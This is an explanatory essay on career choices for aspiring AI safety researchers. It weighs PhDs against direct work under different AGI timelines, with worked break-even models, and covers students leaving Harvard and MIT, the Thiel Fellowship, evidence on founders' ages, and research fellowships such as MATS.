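Lawsen used this to show how to reason about forecasts, not as a realistic estimate. It counts the PhD as six years without output. He thinks a PhD is more like a junior research job, although the first year or two in America often consists largely of classes, and he mentions a well-known alignment paper whose author was in the second year of a PhD. He didn't trust the forecast much either. The forecasters put the chance of AGI before August 2024 at 25%, but it hadn't arrived by then, and in July 2026 Metaculus's median date for the "first general AI system" was still October 2032.

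Readers objected that the calculation treats every year of work before AGI as equally valuable. One argued that if the field grows by 10 to 20% a year, a year of work is worth 10 to 20% more than the same work a year later, because fewer people share the problem. They concluded that a year of work now could be worth three to ten times as much as one in ten years. Compounding 10 to 20% over ten years gives a factor of about 2.6 to 6.2, so a factor of ten needs faster growth, though the field was then growing faster than 10 to 20% a year. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people working for one year cannot achieve what ten people can in ten years.

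Lawsen answered that some work becomes more valuable as AGI approaches, because researchers know better what AGI will look like. Experienced people may also matter more in a field full of newcomers who need direction. And skipping a PhD adds years at the beginning of a career, when the person knows least, rather than years of expert work at the end.

Short timelines weaken the case for a PhD in another way, which Lawsen acknowledged. If AGI comes soon, it will probably come from larger versions of current systems, the kind universities are least able to study. So a doctoral student's research is likely to be least relevant when there is no time to do anything afterwards.

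*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* offers an exercise for choosing a plan. ("Argmax" is mathematical shorthand for the option with the highest value.) A newcomer estimates the chances of AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042 and writes down the best plan for each date and how much good it would do. They then multiply each plan's value by the chance of its date and follow the plan with the highest result. The post was written for people who had recently come to believe in short timelines and were dropping everything to help, often without enough research experience to contribute much. One commenter replied that such people underestimate how much they could do quickly outside research, for example in governance.

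### A worked example

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose a person who goes straight to work produces one unit of useful research a year. A person who does a PhD produces a fraction *f* of a unit a year for *d* years, then *m* units a year after graduating. Work on the problem matters for another *T* years from now.

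If *T* is longer than the PhD, direct work yields *T* and the PhD yields *fd* + *m*(*T* − *d*), so the PhD does better when *T* is greater than *d*(*m* − *f*)/(*m* − 1). If a PhD takes five years, the student is half as productive as a worker during it (*f* = 0.5), and the graduate is one and a half times as productive afterwards (*m* = 1.5), the threshold is 5 × 1/0.5, or 10 years. The graduate therefore needs five years of work after the PhD to make up for the output lost during it.

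The table shows how many years a five-year PhD needs to break even under other assumptions.

| Output during the PhD (*f*) | *m* = 1.25 | *m* = 1.5 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: unrelated topic | 25 | 15 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Half of normal | 15 | 10 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| Four-fifths: safety research from the start | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5.5 |

The topic of the PhD matters more when the gain from training is small. If training raises later output by 25% (*m* = 1.25), a student who does safety research from the start breaks even 16 years earlier than one who spends the PhD on an unrelated topic. If training triples later output, the difference is two years.

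Nobody knows *T*, so suppose that it is equally likely to be 3, 8 or 20 years, and keep *f* at 0.5 and *m* at 1.5. If *T* is 3 years, the student is still in the PhD at the end and has produced 1.5 units, against 3 from direct work. At 8 years, the PhD route produces 7 units and direct work 8. At 20 years, the PhD route produces 25 and direct work 20. Direct work produces more in two of the three cases, including the middle one. But the PhD route produces more on average, with 11.2 units against 10.3, because its advantage in the 20-year case is larger than its losses in the other two. By this measure, a student who planned only for the median forecast would make the wrong choice, which was Lawsen's point about medians.

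The average counts a unit of research equally in all three cases. Direct work comes out ahead instead if work in the three-year case matters more than about 2.7 times as much as work in the others. One reason to give that case more weight is that fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each of them counts for more. Another is that it is easier to see what would be useful in a world that resembles the present. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that the case for extra weight is less clear than it seems. If AI research is automated very soon, the safety community may have plenty of money from its investments in AI companies but no time to spend most of it well. It would also have little time to use controlled AI systems for safety work before far more powerful ones arrived.

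Chughtai's argument about leaving changes the result considerably. Suppose that in the three-year case the student realises after one year that time is short, leaves, and immediately finds a job at normal output. The yield rises from 1.5 to 2.5, and work in that case would have to count more than eight times as much for direct work to come out ahead overall. This calculation is generous to the PhD because it assumes that students notice in time and that the job exists. Lawsen himself remarked that if it takes AGI to change a person's mind, it is too late to switch.

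The result is very sensitive to *m*. With the same three cases and equal weights, the PhD is worse on average if *m* is 1.3 and better if it is 1.4. No one could tell those two values apart by looking at researchers they know. One commenter called a threefold improvement plausible because research is heavy-tailed, with a few people producing most of the value. That shows researchers differ greatly, but it doesn't show that a doctorate makes an ordinary researcher exceptional.

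Measuring *m* would require comparing doctoral graduates with equally able people who went to work instead, after the same number of years. Comparing graduates with beginners would overstate the PhD's benefit, since engineers also improve in five years. Comparing people who have doctorates with people who don't would overstate it too, because universities admitted the first group and may have rejected some of the second. Any comparison would also require measuring the value of people's research, which the field has no agreed way to do. The true value of *m* surely also differs between people. It may be well above 1.5 for a future research lead with an excellent supervisor, and below 1 for an engineer whose skills become outdated, in which case the PhD never makes up for the time it took.

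### Starting in autumn 2027

Someone who applies this winter could start a five-year PhD in autumn 2027 and finish in about 2032. Under the model's first set of assumptions, the PhD is worthwhile only if safety research by humans still matters in autumn 2037.

Current forecasts fall on both sides of that date. In April and August 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project expected a system able to take over the programming at an AI company (an "automated coder") around 2028 to 2030, during the student's first three years. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters' median dates were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032, about when the student would graduate, for the "first general AI system".

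The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and they use a demanding definition, under which the AI must be better than 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. If research still mattered until 2050, the PhD in the model would come out well ahead. But the institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

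Much of this spread comes from the definitions, and none of the dates is *T*. An automated coder would not by itself make a research lead's judgement obsolete. It might make that judgement more valuable for a while, because choosing the right experiments becomes a larger part of the work once machines can run them cheaply. It would be worse for people who skip the PhD to become engineers, since the system would take over their work first. The model assumes that direct work stays equally valuable throughout, so it may be too optimistic for them. But if research is automated soon after coding, the PhD student will have spent those years learning a skill that people no longer need.

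More recent career advice also allows for a range of AGI dates. In *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, which 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026, its co-founder describes three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau that lasts for decades. Todd thinks not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, and that a new graduate should time a career differently from a senior official, who can influence events now.

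Because timelines are so uncertain, a student's actual offers deserve more weight than the forecasts. If a student works on safety from the first year of a PhD, is 80% as productive as a worker during it and becomes 1.5 times as productive afterwards, the PhD would break even in 2034. The same PhD on an unrelated subject would not break even until 2042.

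## Why are students leaving university for AI safety?

A few undergraduates have applied the argument from short timelines to degrees they had already started. The best-known account of them is Victoria Feng's *Fear of Super Intelligent AI Is Driving Harvard and MIT Students to Drop Out*, which Forbes published in August 2025. The article describes only a handful of people. News sites summarised it, but opinion writers made the trend sound larger, and Hooper, who blogs for the Times of Israel, wrote of an "exodus".

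### The documented cases

Alice Blair entered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023. She hoped to meet other people who wanted to make AI safe and was apparently disappointed, according to *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, Landymore's summary of a Forbes article. She told Forbes that she had been "concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI". Students who entered in 2023 would normally graduate in spring 2027, so in August 2025 her fear was about the next two years. Blair became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and has no plans to go back. Forbes called her departure a permanent leave of absence, so it is unclear whether MIT would still hold a place for her. It is also unclear whether she had the job before she decided to leave.

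Nikola Jurković, whom reports often mention alongside her, gave Forbes an argument for leaving university, but he graduated from Harvard, where he was active in the AI safety club. His case shows that a student can expect AGI within a few years, get involved in AI safety on campus and still finish the degree.

Forbes also described a Harvard student of physics and computer science who had left in autumn 2024 to work full time at Redwood Research. His brother, girlfriend and roommate had also taken leave from Harvard, and all three were working at OpenAI. Forbes did not say whether they had those jobs lined up before they took leave, or whether they worked on safety. The four were close and probably influenced each other's decisions, so they are weaker evidence of a trend than four strangers would be.

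None of these five students had deferred the start of their degree, and Forbes described Blair and at least three of the others as on leave. All five had been admitted to Harvard or MIT, and admission is itself a credential, because an employer can check it and knows how few applicants get in. A student who leaves a less selective university after two years has less to show an employer.

Nobody has published a count of students who leave university for AI safety. Harvard and MIT together have about 11,000 undergraduates, and every year some of them take time off because of illness, money, family or a start-up. To show that more students are leaving for AI safety, someone would have to compare how many left before and after 2025 and find out why.

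MATS's application records don't show a wave of dropouts either. Before the summer 2026 cohort, the share of applicants with no college education was flat, and the share in the bachelor's category, which may include dropouts, was falling. The records could still miss a small increase, because a dozen extra dropouts among more than a thousand applicants would hardly change either figure.

### Extinction, automation and urgency

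Reports about these students tend to merge three reasons for leaving: AI may kill everyone, it may take over the student's future career, and work on AI safety counts most if done now. These reasons support different decisions.

Blair told Forbes that she expected human extinction "in a large majority of the scenarios". Such a risk makes a degree less valuable, because the student pays for it now and gets most of the benefit later. A student who sees a 50% chance of being alive to use the degree should count its later benefits at half their usual value, not zero.

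The fear of extinction also doesn't show that leaving would help. Someone who expected to die in two years, and could do nothing about it, might sensibly spend the time at university with friends. If the student's work could make extinction less likely, that is a good reason to do it, but the decision then depends on how useful the work is. Blair's choice of job suggests she wanted to help as well as to avoid wasting her time.

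Jurković told Forbes that if AI is going to automate a person's career by the end of the decade, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career". He thought AGI was perhaps four years away and full automation of the economy five or six.

On his longer estimate, a student with three years of study left could work for three years after graduating, or for six by leaving at once, which would double the length of the career. If the student could instead expect to work for 40 years by leaving now, finishing the degree would still leave 37, so leaving would lengthen the career by only about 8%. The argument therefore depends heavily on the forecast. It also assumes that the student can start the same career immediately without the degree. The calculation concerns only the length of the student's own working life, so it would apply equally to careers outside AI safety.

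The assumption that students can start work immediately is doubtful for those who worry most about automation. In one online discussion, a computer-science undergraduate due to graduate in 2028 felt worse at coding than ChatGPT and expected too many graduates to compete for too few junior jobs. AI is already reducing the number of internships and entry-level jobs through which graduates usually get into technology companies, according to a Russian news report on Sam Altman's remark that two years of college were enough for him (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Сэм Альтман советует студентам учиться 2 года вместо 4*). A shortage of junior jobs gives students who already have an offer a reason to hurry, but it makes leaving riskier for those without one.

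Someone in the same discussion warned the undergraduate against treating a popular Metaculus forecast of AGI as the date when careers end. The question requires an AI system to pass four hard tests, one of which is to assemble a complicated model car. None of the tests requires it to remember its work and act coherently for weeks, as most jobs do, so an AI system could pass all four while many jobs still needed people. AI could also automate programming first and everything else much later.

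Someone who accepts the forecast may still prefer to study. Chouhan, in *25-year-old AI investor advises his younger sisters to study the classics*, reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs an AI hedge fund, believes groups of AI agents could eventually handle most white-collar tasks. Aschenbrenner said he tells his two younger sisters, who are still in school, to study the classics. He was not talking about whether to leave university. But if AI makes most job training obsolete, students have less reason to choose a subject for its job prospects and can choose one that interests them.

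Of the three reasons, only the belief that work done now counts most bears directly on whether leaving helps with AI safety. That belief has been gaining support. According to *AI #194*, an issue of thezvi's weekly newsletter, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his baseline date for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, to 2027 after a November 2026 report on how fast AI was speeding up AI research. In the same issue, thezvi considered the risk real but thought people had changed their minds too much, and advised readers to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

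Even a correct forecast doesn't show what a particular 20-year-old can contribute. Leaving is justified only if the student has useful work to go to and can do much more of it outside university than inside. The Redwood student had a full-time position at a research organisation. Many people who hurry into the field don't have enough research experience to get such a position, and a student who leaves without a job may spend much of the supposedly decisive period looking for one.

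The gain in time is also smaller than it looks. A student with two years left who works full-time on AI safety for three months each summer will do six months of work before graduating. Leaving now would allow 24 months, a gain of 18. Part-time research during term would reduce the gain further. The months gained would also be among the student's first in the field, when most people still need a lot of help.

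### Noam Brown's advice and the replies

The most prominent recent advice to leave comes from Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who was one of the main people behind o1, the company's first reasoning model. He gave it in a 24 November 2026 episode of *Training Data*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*, Brown said promising students should drop out and join the labs now, and called this his most controversial opinion. He expects rapid progress for the next two years. He has hired people who left university before finishing their final undergraduate year, and said they did exceptionally well.

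Brown's hires show that some students are ready for a lab before they graduate. But these students had completed most of their degrees and, more importantly, OpenAI had chosen them. We can learn little from his experience about a second-year student with no offer, because the people he remembers would not include those nobody hired. Nor does it show that leaving improved anyone's career, since the same students might have done as well or better by joining a year later. Brown also works for a company that competes for these people, though this doesn't make him wrong.

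Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist and a colleague of Brown's, called it "relatively bad advice" to copy the steps of successful people, as Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Exec Says Job-Seekers Should Stop Following This Common But 'Bad Advice'* reports. He explained that their public CVs often omit failures and periods of uncertainty, and that their choices depended on the conditions of the time. Chatterji was not replying to Brown, but his objection applies here too.

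It also applies to Brown's own career, where it partly supports his position. He has a PhD in computer science from Carnegie Mellon University. When the interviewer asked why he hadn't dropped out himself, he said he had studied before the current boom in AI. This is a fair answer, since students missed less by staying at university ten years ago. It leaves open how much of his success he owes to the doctorate, and whether people who skip such training can do similar work later.

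Brown based his advice on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help to develop more advanced ones. In the same interview he said that limited computing power and dependence on human experts for some tasks were still obstacles to it. If human experts remain a bottleneck, expertise may be worth some years of study even on his view of progress. But a student good enough to get into OpenAI may well gain that expertise faster there than at university.

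His advice was also about joining AI labs in general. A student who wants to reduce the risk from advanced AI could add to it by taking a job making models more capable. Some people in AI safety think such a job is still worthwhile for the experience and influence, while others think it does more harm than good. Either way, a student who leaves university for the sake of safety has reason to look at what the job involves as well as who is offering it.

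Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, gave the opposite advice in a July 2025 post on X. He told students not to drop out to start or join a start-up. He wrote that other, probably better, opportunities would come along, but that they could not get their college years back.

People with short timelines reject the first half of this argument. They think Graham's point about start-ups doesn't carry over because there may be no later opportunity to make AI safe. The second half is harder to dismiss. A student can complete the courses at 25, but by then their friends will have graduated, and it is harder to spend a year trying subjects with no particular aim. Students differ greatly in how much they value these things. Blair went to MIT partly to meet people who shared her concerns, and working at a safety organisation was a good way to find them.

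A doctoral student also told the undergraduate from the class of 2028 that they would strongly discourage almost anyone from dropping out without an excellent alternative. The doctoral student suspected that AI would soon be able to do a PhD like theirs, but thought that a degree might become more valuable as a signal. If AI helps weak candidates produce good answers on hiring tests, the tests will separate candidates less well, and employers may give more weight to credentials that take years to earn.

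In Spence's terms, AI weakens the test as a signal by making it easier for less able candidates. But AI also makes coursework easier for them, so a degree keeps its value only if universities can still tell who has done the work, for instance through supervised exams. Employers can supervise hiring tests too. Whether the doctoral student's prediction comes true therefore depends on whether universities or employers adapt faster.

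### Leave of absence or withdrawal

Newspapers use "dropping out" both for students who give up their place and for those who might return within a year. Harvard and MIT allow undergraduates in good standing to take a voluntary leave of absence and return without competing for admission again, subject to conditions and time limits. Students who withdraw from an American university generally have to apply for readmission, and the university can refuse. Those who leave with academic or disciplinary problems usually face stricter conditions.

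Even an approved leave has drawbacks. A year's salary can reduce a student's financial aid after they return. Borrowers normally have to start repaying American federal student loans six months after they stop attending, even if the university is holding their place. Foreign students may lose the right to stay in the country.

For a student who is allowed to take leave, withdrawing has almost no advantage. Either way, the student can move to another city and work full time, but only a student on leave can easily return. That option matters because the case for leaving depends on forecasts that may soon look wrong. A leave of one or two years would cover much or all of the period in which Brown expects rapid progress. If AI has transformed the world by the end of it, an unfinished degree will be a minor problem, and if 2029 looks mostly normal, the student can go back.

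A job offer makes a bigger difference than the type of leave. Suppose that students take one year off, and that those who stay enrolled can work on AI safety for three months in the summer. Students who leave with an offer do twelve months of work instead of three. Now suppose that half of those who leave without an offer find a job after searching for six months. That half does six months of work and the rest do none, so the average is three months, the same as staying enrolled.

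The numbers are invented, and the comparison is a little unfair because a student who cannot find a job in a year might not find a summer placement either. But fellowships and internships often take students for a few months at a time, so a student can find out in one summer whether they are good at the work and whether anyone wants to employ them.

Withdrawing is also riskier for students without a job offer. If three in ten students with jobs later want to return, and the university refuses one in five applications for readmission, 6% of students with jobs will be unable to finish a degree they still want. If seven in ten of those without jobs want to return, the figure is 14%. Almost all of these people could have returned if they had taken leave instead.

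A leave can still become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Chris Olah took a year off to attend a friend's trial and never returned to his degree. This turned out well for him, but another student may stay in a mediocre job because going back feels like admitting a mistake. Setting a date to review the decision would help, particularly if it falls before the university's deadline for returning.

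The terms of the offer also matter. A three-month contract gives much less security than a permanent post. Some employers will hold a place until the student graduates, so a student who stays misses some months of work but keeps the job. Others may still take the student for a summer.

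## Does Silicon Valley's experience support dropping out?

The careers of Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and Steve Jobs are weak evidence for dropping out to work on AI safety. Three famous founders don't represent founders in general, and a safety researcher does a very different job. Gates and Zuckerberg left Harvard, Jobs left Reed College, and each built one of the world's largest companies. Hindustan Times' *Tech elite's new school aims to replace university* reports that people in Silicon Valley often cite them to argue that nobody needs a degree to do the same.

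### The Thiel Fellowship

The investor Peter Thiel created a programme based on this precedent. According to *Permission to Think For Yourself* (Martins, 2026), he and three associates thought of it on a flight to San Francisco in 2010, the day before he announced it on stage. They called it "the anti-Rhodes scholarship", after the award that sends graduates to Oxford. The first class, in 2011, had 24 members under the age of 20, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Peter Thiel gives $100,000 each for 24 youths to skip college*. Each received $100,000 to spend two years on a project of their own.

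The Thiel Fellowship grant is now $250,000 over two years, and the age limit is 22. The fellowship's *FAQ*, written when the grant was $200,000, says that applicants must not have a degree, current students must drop out to accept, and the foundation takes no share in fellows' companies. The website now says that fellows "skip or stop out of college", and stopping out usually means leaving with the option to return.

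The organisers tried to choose people without relying on grades. Danielle Strachman, who ran the programme in its early years, had co-founded and run a charter school. When the staff discussed a finalist, she sometimes asked them to close their eyes and vote with a thumb up or down, as she had done with nine- and ten-year-olds. She thought this brought out judgements that a form couldn't capture. As the fellowship became famous, being chosen became an achievement in itself, and Martins suggests that the fellowship may have become the kind of credential it was meant to replace.

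Chris Olah is the fellowship's clearest link to AI safety. He was one of the fellows Strachman helped to select. He had already left university when he won the grant, so it kept him out of university but didn't prompt him to leave. In an April 2026 report on the latest class, Chowdhry (2026), in *Thiel Foundation*, lists Anthropic among the companies that former fellows founded. Olah was one of several co-founders, and he had spent years at Google and OpenAI before the company began. A two-year grant from 2012 probably deserves little of the credit for a company founded about nine years later.

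The 2026 class has twelve members, whose projects include self-driving forklifts, a food-delivery app and software for recruiters. One fellow is building general AI systems that learn from the internet. Chowdhry does not describe any of the projects as AI safety work, so the programme is mainly evidence about young people who start companies.

Olah also told 80,000 Hours that some of the fellows who thrived had finished an undergraduate degree before they were 20, and that many others had already completed large projects in software or science. The first group had not skipped university, and the fellowship's current rules would exclude them.

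### Two years of college, or none

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left Stanford in 2005 after two years to co-found Loopt, a location-sharing app. In August 2026 he told an audience of technology interns that two years had been the "exact right amount of time" for him and that staying longer would have brought sharply diminishing returns. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says four years is too long for college* (2026) reports that he thought college should perhaps be shorter for everyone. He valued his two years there because he met people, lived on his own and worked on projects, so his remarks support a shorter degree more than no degree. He also admitted that "you don't get to run the experiment twice", and no one knows what he would have done if he had graduated.

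Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, is less sure that he needed to hurry. He left MIT within months to start a software company, sold it for $5 million, went back, and left again a year later to start Stripe. He had believed that the opportunities in Silicon Valley would soon be gone, which he now calls "a poor intuition" (Fore, 2026, *Despite dropping out of MIT to build $159 billion fintech Stripe*). Collison doesn't think leaving did him any harm, since nobody has ever cared that he left. But he sold a company as a teenager, so he may not be the best judge of how much leaving harms other people.

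More and more founders at Y Combinator, the start-up investor, mention in their pitches that they dropped out, according to tportal's *Diploma kao teret*, a Croatian summary of a TechCrunch article from January 2026. Katie Jacobs Stanton, who founded the investment fund Moxxie Ventures, said people take this as a sign of conviction. A professor described a student who left in the final semester because a degree might put investors off. The student had paid for nearly all of the education but gave up the degree, the one part that other employers could easily check. But Yuri Sagalov of the investment firm General Catalyst said he makes no distinction between a founder who graduated and one who left in the final year.

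Companies have also begun to recruit people before they start a degree. Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, launched its Meritocracy Fellowship in April 2025. VietNamNet describes it as a paid four-month internship for school leavers who are not going to university. Someone who dislikes it can apply to university the following year, so it is much less risky than leaving a degree halfway through.

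### The Andreessen Horowitz academy

Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI start-ups, announced the most ambitious of these schemes in September 2026. The Horowitz Andreessen Academy will be a for-profit school in San Francisco, and about 50 students will start in September 2027. The first year is free, and each student gets $50,000 of computing credits and $5,000 for travel. The academy hopes to offer a two-year course from 2028, at $60,000 to $90,000 a year.

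Roytburg (2026) reports in *'We believe in college'* that the Horowitz Andreessen Academy has no accreditation, awards no degree and guarantees neither a job nor a paid internship. Its chief executive, Gagan Biyani, says in *Introducing the Horowitz Andreessen Academy* (2026) that it will also have no traditional grades, tests or homework. Students will spend most of their time on projects they choose. They can also take courses lasting two days to four weeks, and they will work at a company from June to August.

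Attending the academy may not lead to a job at a frontier lab. Its ten founding partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta, but Biyani told Roytburg that the partners' commitments vary and that some will not hire students. Some are contributing computing power or advice on the courses. Another 50 or so companies have promised only to interview or consider the students. Reports differ on whether the AI companies invested. CBS News' *Andreessen Horowitz launches AI school as college alternative* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the investors behind the academy's $42 million, while Roytburg attributes the money to Andreessen Horowitz and a group of individuals.

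Biyani describes admission to the Horowitz Andreessen Academy as "proof of work", meaning that applicants show what they have already made, but they must also send school transcripts and test scores. According to CBS News, the academy wants people who have just left school or have completed up to two years at an "elite university", so it relies on the judgement of the institutions it competes with. The early applicants on its website include one who built a robot arm from scratch and one whose non-profit has more than 300 chapters.

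The academy may also train researchers, though it has not taught anyone yet. Erik Torenberg, who helped to launch it, writes in *Introducing Horowitz Andreessen Academy* that students interested in research will have mentors from frontier labs and will present their work at ICML and ICLR, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Students who manage this will leave with a credential that any lab recognises, because reviewers at those conferences reject most papers.

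If the academy's first students do well, it will be hard to tell how much the academy contributed. The economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote a book arguing that college is mostly a credential, expects the academy to work for its first 50 students. He doubts the same approach would work even for the best 5,000.

### Five successes in a hundred

Fortune (2025) lists successful former Thiel fellows and says they "prove that dropping out can result in serious success". A single example is enough to prove that, but a student deciding whether to leave needs to know how often dropouts succeed, and whether the successful ones would have done worse by staying.

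Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing conclusions from successes without seeing the failures. Suppose 10,000 talented students start university, 100 leave, and five of them become well known. Journalists write about those five, so readers never hear of the other 95. Of the 9,900 who stay, 200 become well known.

Counting everyone removes the survivorship bias, and the success rate is then 5% for the leavers and about 2% for the stayers. This gap doesn't show that leaving helped, because the 100 leavers were not a random sample. They may have been unusually able, or already had a promising company. If they would have had a 5% chance of becoming well known by staying, leaving didn't improve their chances. If they would have had an 8% chance, the group had three fewer successes because they left, even though they did more than twice as well as the stayers.

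The Thiel Fellowship selects strongly, so its fellows would probably have done better than average anyway. A good way to estimate its effect would be to compare them with applicants who only just missed out. Martins mentions 40 binders on the first year's finalists. If each binder covered one person, 24 finalists became fellows and 16 did not. Those groups are far too small to learn from, because at a success rate of 5% one would expect about one success in each.

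The fellowship has supported more than 300 people. If another 300 applicants nearly won, and a grant raised the chance of success from 5% to 10%, about 30 fellows would succeed compared with about 15 runners-up. That difference would be unlikely to be due to luck. But it would reflect the combined effect of leaving university and receiving $250,000, introductions to investors and association with a famous name, none of which a student gets simply by leaving.

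### How old are successful founders?

*Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) avoided survivorship bias by using government records on American companies and their founders. The records covered more than 2.7 million founders, according to *When It Comes to Entrepreneurs, Youth Isn't Everything*, NBER's 2018 summary of an earlier version of the paper. Among the fastest-growing 0.1% of new companies, the average founder was 45 when the company began, slightly older than the average of about 42 that Silicon Canals gives for all founders.

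The pattern was similar in high-technology industries and in places with many start-ups. Founders who had already worked in the same industry were also much more likely to succeed. Jeff Bezos, who started Amazon at 30, likewise thinks the extra ten years of experience improved its chances.

The study is good evidence against the idea that founders do best when they are very young. It is much weaker evidence about dropping out, because it measured age and not education. A 45-year-old founder may have left university at 20 and worked for 25 years. If industry experience matters so much, someone could even use the study to argue for starting work sooner.

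The data on 2.7 million founders also leave room for exceptions at the very top. One in a thousand of those founders is about 2,700 people, and companies as large as Microsoft or Facebook are far rarer. The data also predate the current AI boom. Altman argues that one person with enough access to AI can now build a whole start-up alone, and if he is right, experience and staff may matter less than they did. According to Inc. Russia, the head of Y Combinator said in October 2025 that the number of founders aged 18 to 22 on its programme was growing faster. That shows more young people are trying, but it will take years to see how many succeed.

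Evidence on founders' education is thinner. The Croatian summary says research finds that the great majority of successful start-ups have founders with degrees, often postgraduate ones, but it doesn't name a study. Even if this is right, it has the same weakness as the list of successful dropouts. If nine in ten founders have degrees, nine in ten successful founders will have them even when a degree makes no difference.

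### Founders and researchers

A founder has to persuade investors and customers, and neither usually needs to see a degree. Customers can try the product, and investors can profit even if most of the founders they back fail. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of 100 companies, 99 fail, and the last returns $300 million. The investor has tripled the money, while 99 founders have lost their companies. This is one reason to be careful with investors' advice to leave university. Andreessen Horowitz hopes to invest in companies that its students start, according to Inc. Russia, and it can make a large profit from them even if most of the students would have been better off at university.

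Hindustan Times' *Forget Wall Street. Elite Students Are Spending Their Summers on Startup Dreams* quotes a Yale student at a student start-up house who had raised $600,000 for her company. She said that "any serious founder will drop out", because she had made a promise to her investors. But Ann Miura-Ko of the venture capital firm Floodgate told students at the house to stay in school, because it is hard to know whether an idea will become a billion-dollar company.

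A student who wants to reduce the risk from AI might reasonably think like the investor with 100 companies. If a few researchers produce most of the valuable work, a one-in-a-hundred chance of a breakthrough could be worth taking for the world's sake, even if the student would probably be better off with a safer career. This is a reason to attempt ambitious research at some point, but it doesn't show that the chance of a breakthrough is higher at 20 than after a few years of training.

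Mistakes in AI safety research can also go unnoticed for longer than mistakes in a start-up. A start-up that makes something nobody wants runs out of money, but a flawed test of whether an AI model is dangerous can reassure people for years, because there are no customers to reject it and the danger may not appear until much later. The mistake then does more harm than wasting the researcher's time. Experienced colleagues catch some of these errors, so this is a strong argument against leaving university to work alone and a weaker one against leaving to join a good team.

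Jan Leike once advised aspiring alignment researchers to take nearly the opposite path from the dropout founder's. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, an interview from his time at DeepMind, he recommended finishing a degree in computer science and mathematics, choosing the harder courses, and publishing a paper before applying for a PhD. He then recommended finding a supervisor with plenty of time. He said DeepMind's safety team wanted more people with a machine-learning PhD "or equivalent experience", a phrase that doesn't specify how they should have gained that experience.

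Benjamin Jones, one of the economists who studied founders' ages, told Kellogg Insight that great achievements in science also tend to come in middle age rather than in the twenties. This may apply less to a new field. Olah says that mathematics takes years to learn because earlier researchers have built up so much of it. When he started on interpretability, there was little earlier work to study. Newcomers now have more to learn, though good explanations can help them learn it faster.

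The comparison with founders works better for research engineers, who learn much of the job by doing it and can show employers what they have built. Daniel Ziegler, who had left a machine-learning PhD at Stanford, got an engineering job at OpenAI in about 2018 by preparing for the daily work. 80,000 Hours reports that he started from a list of 50 key papers on deep reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error. Olah also thinks people learn research technique best by programming alongside someone who is good at it. He finds research taste harder to develop because feedback is so slow.

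Gabriel Petersson went much further without a degree. VietNamNet reports, based on his own account and his LinkedIn profile, that he left secondary school in Sweden in 2019 to join a small start-up and learned to program because the job required it. He then worked as a software engineer at Dataland and at Midjourney, which makes an image generator, before joining the team behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator. He taught himself machine learning by asking ChatGPT for a project, having it write the code, fixing the errors with its help, and asking about each part until he understood it. He says he now does a job normally reserved for people with PhDs.

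Petersson's advice is to show companies that you can program and make them money, which he says is all they want. This advice suits a commercial product like Sora better than safety research, which may be valuable without earning anything. He also had several jobs between leaving school and joining OpenAI, and each gave the next employer something to check. A student who leaves university with no work to show doesn't yet have a degree or a record like his to offer an employer.

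## Can a research fellowship replace a degree?

Research fellowships let newcomers build a research record within months. The best-known ones pay their fellows, usually last three to six months, and do not require a degree. Fellows can gain some research skill and a way to show their ability, but not the formal qualification for university posts that a doctorate gives.

### From unknown applicant to job candidate

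An employer considering a 23-year-old programmer whom nobody in the field knows can quickly test her coding, but not whether she would make progress on a research question over several months. If she does a fellowship, someone else finds that out before the employer hires her.

Admission is the first evidence a fellow can show an employer, and she has it before the fellowship starts. For summer 2026, MATS received about 2,200 applications, advanced roughly 600 people to the stage where mentors choose, and made about 120 offers, or about one for every 18 applicants.

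Then she gets a mentor. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with theirs and messages in between, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with planning and obstacles. The weekly hour with a mentor is twice the minimum that Gleave and colleagues recommend for people learning to do research, though the mentoring lasts only 12 weeks. The mentor also sees how she reacts when an experiment fails, which is hard to learn from an interview.

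She also has to finish something. MATS fellows normally submit a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. When Anthropic launched its fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, it wanted every fellow to be first or joint first author of a paper by the end. A paper helps her with employers who have never heard of the fellowship, since they can read it and judge her work.

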